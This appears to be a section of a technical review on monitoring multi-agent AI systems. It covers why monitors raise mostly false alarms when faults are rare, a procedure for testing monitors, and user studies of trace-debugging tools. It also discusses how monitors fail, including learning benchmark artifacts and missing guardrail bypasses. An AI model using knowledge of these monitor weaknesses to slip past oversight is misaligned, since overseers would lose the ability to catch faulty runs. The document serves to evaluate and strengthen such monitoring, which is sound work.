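A monitor that scores well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the newsroom has 10,000 runs, of which 1% are faulty, and its monitor detects 90% of the faulty runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, the editor would spend almost 100 hours investigating, including more than 80 on false alarms.

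Let π be the share of runs that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The precision, or share of alarms that are right, is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The same monitor, with d = 90% and f = 5%, gives very different results as π changes:

| Faulty runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 91%, as in AgentChaosBench | 99% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

For half of the alarms to be right when 1% of runs are faulty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Proving that a monitor is this good takes far more clean runs than most tests contain. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of f for which this chance is 5%:

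f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A monitor that raised no false alarms on the 25 controls in AgentChaosBench would have a bound of about 11%, so it could still raise about 1,100 false alarms in the newsroom's 10,000 runs. Qwen3-14B raised the fewest false alarms of the five models, with one, and its bound is about 18%. A tester would need about 330 clean runs without an alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.9%. Even that assumes that the test runs resemble the newsroom's real work.

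A second monitor could review the first monitor's alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, 81 correct alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two monitors that read the same trace, or run on the same model, will often make the same mistakes. If the second monitor repeated every mistake of the first, all 495 false alarms would remain.

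### A procedure for testing a monitor

In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues conclude that a claim based on logs needs suitable evidence, a reference to compare it with and a way to validate it. For a newsroom that wants to test its own monitor, this could mean the following steps:

1. Tune the monitor on some systems and test it on others. With AgentChaosBench, a developer could set the thresholds on four systems and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each system has had a turn. Han's tests on Co-STORM showed that a diagnoser can behave quite differently on a new system.

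2. Remove every sign of the injection, including accidental ones. AgentChaosBench deletes the injector's own marks, but its slow tools are all slow by about 15 seconds, and a monitor trained on these traces could learn to look for that number. The delays should vary. In MAS-FIRE, a language model writes many of the errors, so a monitor could learn to recognise its style. The tester can guard against this by having the same model reword some correct messages without adding an error.

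3. Include runs that are new but harmless. The newsroom could add a tool, reword an agent's role or ask for an unusually long article, and count the alarms on these runs separately.

4. Include successful runs in which an agent broke a rule, such as Han's run with the two copied reports. A monitor that checks rules should report such a run, while one that predicts failure should let it continue. Injected faults that the agents overcome are a good source of these cases.

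5. Measure the delay. The tester should record when the fault occurred, when the alarm came and when the agents first did something irreversible. If a monitor detects 90% of faults but raises only half of those alarms before publication, it can prevent at most 45% of the failures. AgentChaosBench gives the diagnosers complete traces, so it can't measure this.

6. Check the calibration. Of the runs that receive a score of 0.9, about 90% should fail. A monitor that meets this standard on a test set where half the runs fail won't meet it in a newsroom where 1% do. If the signs of failure look the same in both places, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in the test, 1 to 11 in the newsroom, and a real probability of about 8%.

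7. Delete decisive evidence and see whether the verdict changes to "unknown". Han's models often gave a definite verdict after such deletions. AgentChaosBench doesn't offer "unknown" as an answer, so a diagnoser gets no credit for recognising that one trace can't settle whether someone bypassed a guardrail.

8. Repeat the test, and run it again whenever a model changes. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro a second time on the same traces, its first guess changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly moved. If the monitor's model changes, the newsroom can reuse its stored traces. If the agents' model changes, it needs new runs, because the new agents may make different mistakes.

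### Do explanations help people repair systems?

An accurate diagnosis is of little use if developers can't act on it. Several studies gave people tools for reading traces, but most measured what the participants found or felt, not whether the system worked better afterwards.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that summarises a run in three layers, from top to bottom: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the detailed log. Twelve people who had built multi-agent systems each examined two failed runs of Magentic-One, one with DiLLS and one with an ordinary chronological log. They had 20 minutes for each run.

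Participants reported an average of 3.67 failures per run with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 on a five-point scale, and they found the work less demanding. The interface helped most with bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see in a long list of messages. One participant said he had never realised that agents could skip a task.

Nobody had established which failures the runs in Sheng and colleagues' study contained, so some of the additional failures participants reported may not have been real. The researchers asked for evidence of each failure but didn't have participants change the system to test their ideas. If a language model's summary misled a participant into reporting a failure that hadn't happened, the study would have counted it as a failure found and might also have recorded a gain in confidence.

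Participants also agreed with one another more when they used DiLLS. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures were reported by all three people who examined the run, compared with 20% with the log. But DiLLS marks some plans and actions as unsuccessful, and all three people saw the same marks, so they may have agreed partly because they followed the interface.

AGDebugger goes further by letting users edit a message in a failed run and have the agents continue from there. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a two-part study. In the first part, six participants looked for errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a simpler version that didn't allow edits. They described the errors equally well with both, although five of the six preferred AGDebugger. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before editing anything.

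In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors from the first part and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. With so few participants, the true success rate could be from about 3% to 65%. This part also had no comparison group. The participants made 24 edits to messages, 14 of which gave an agent more specific instructions. For example, one participant told the web-browsing agent to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading the first row.

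Participants rated the ability to go back and try again 4.9 out of 5, and several said it helped them understand the agents. But editing a message changes only that run. No participant changed an agent's settings, apparently because they worried about breaking something, so even the two who succeeded had not fixed the system for the next question. A single successful continuation could also have been luck.

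*XAgen* (2025) describes a tool that shows a multi-agent workflow as a flowchart and has a language model judge each agent's output. Eight participants used it to try to repair faulty workflows by revising the agents' configuration files, and they rated it above a combination of raw logs and an existing monitoring tool. Some copied parts of the judge's reasoning directly into the agents' prompts, which makes the judge's accuracy especially important. The study didn't measure that accuracy, how long the repairs took, or whether they were correct. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 20 participants did better with structured explanations than with raw traces, but it concerns coding agents, not failures between agents.

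A stronger study would give developers the same failed system and randomly assign each of them to receive the trace alone, the trace with a correct explanation, or the trace with a plausible but wrong explanation. Each developer would change the system, and the researchers would run the changed version many times on new tasks. The group given wrong explanations matters because a monitor will sometimes be wrong, and the newsroom's editor needs to know whether people notice. Such a study would have to be much larger than existing ones. If 25% of developers could repair the system from the trace alone and 50% could with a correct explanation, researchers would need about 58 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
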